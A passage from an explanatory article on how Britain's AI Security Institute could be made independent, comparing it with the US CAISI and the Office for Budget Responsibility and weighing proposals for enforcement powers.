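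If the government moved AISI into GCHQ, the Freedom of Information Act would no longer cover the institute, and the Intelligence and Security Committee would become its main overseer. AISI would also find it harder to recruit researchers from abroad. The NCSC publishes useful advice despite being part of a secret agency, but GCHQ would have the final say over what AISI published. AISI can get much of the benefit of joining GCHQ through secondments, without these drawbacks.

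Placing an institute in a civilian department does not guarantee openness, as the American case shows. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, is part of the US Commerce Department. In June 2026 the Trump administration told it to stop publishing its assessments while officials implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Security officials, including the National Cyber Director, wanted more say over testing, which CAISI continued in private.

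In April the White House had also asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials linked the request to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. OpenAI was among the companies that defended CAISI's role. Companies may find a civilian tester easier to deal with than a security agency, so they can be useful allies for a body that wants independence from the state. That support becomes a problem if the tester later has to criticise them.

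Later in June, a congressional committee backed a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The British government has also promised AISI a legal basis. Its effect would depend on the wording. An Act that merely recorded AISI's existence would make the institute harder to abolish, but ministers could still stop its publications.

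The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes independent forecasts of Britain's public finances, is a useful model. Ministers appoint its leaders, but the law requires it to work impartially, lets it decide how to do its work and gives it a right to the government information it needs. It cannot punish anyone. Parliament could give AISI similar protection, with an exception for secret material. This would make AISI more independent of ministers, though it would still depend on developers for access to models.

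Some people also want AISI to have enforcement powers. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList opinion piece, proposed making AISI the regulator that enforces a ban on developing superintelligence (AI smarter than humans). Ministers have been more cautious. When an MP asked Kyle in July 2025 whether he would give AISI statutory powers, his junior minister Feryal Clark answered that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them. In August 2026 Narayan said the government would consider compulsory testing if it proved the best way to protect the public.

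The business committee wants a separate regulator that could pause dangerous training, block a model's release or suspend a service. A company may be more willing to show AISI an unfinished model if AISI can't punish it, just as a hacked company may be more willing to call the NCSC than a regulator. But this works only if AISI doesn't have to tell the regulator everything it learns, and the regulator can't act on a dangerous fault it doesn't know about.

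A separate regulator would also need people who understand frontier models, and AISI already struggles to compete for them. LabourList's proposal avoids building the same expertise twice, but the committee's plan poses less risk to AISI's current testing, which still depends on companies volunteering their models. Any new powers would have limited reach, because most leading developers are in the United States and China. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company whose own government objected might delay its British release.
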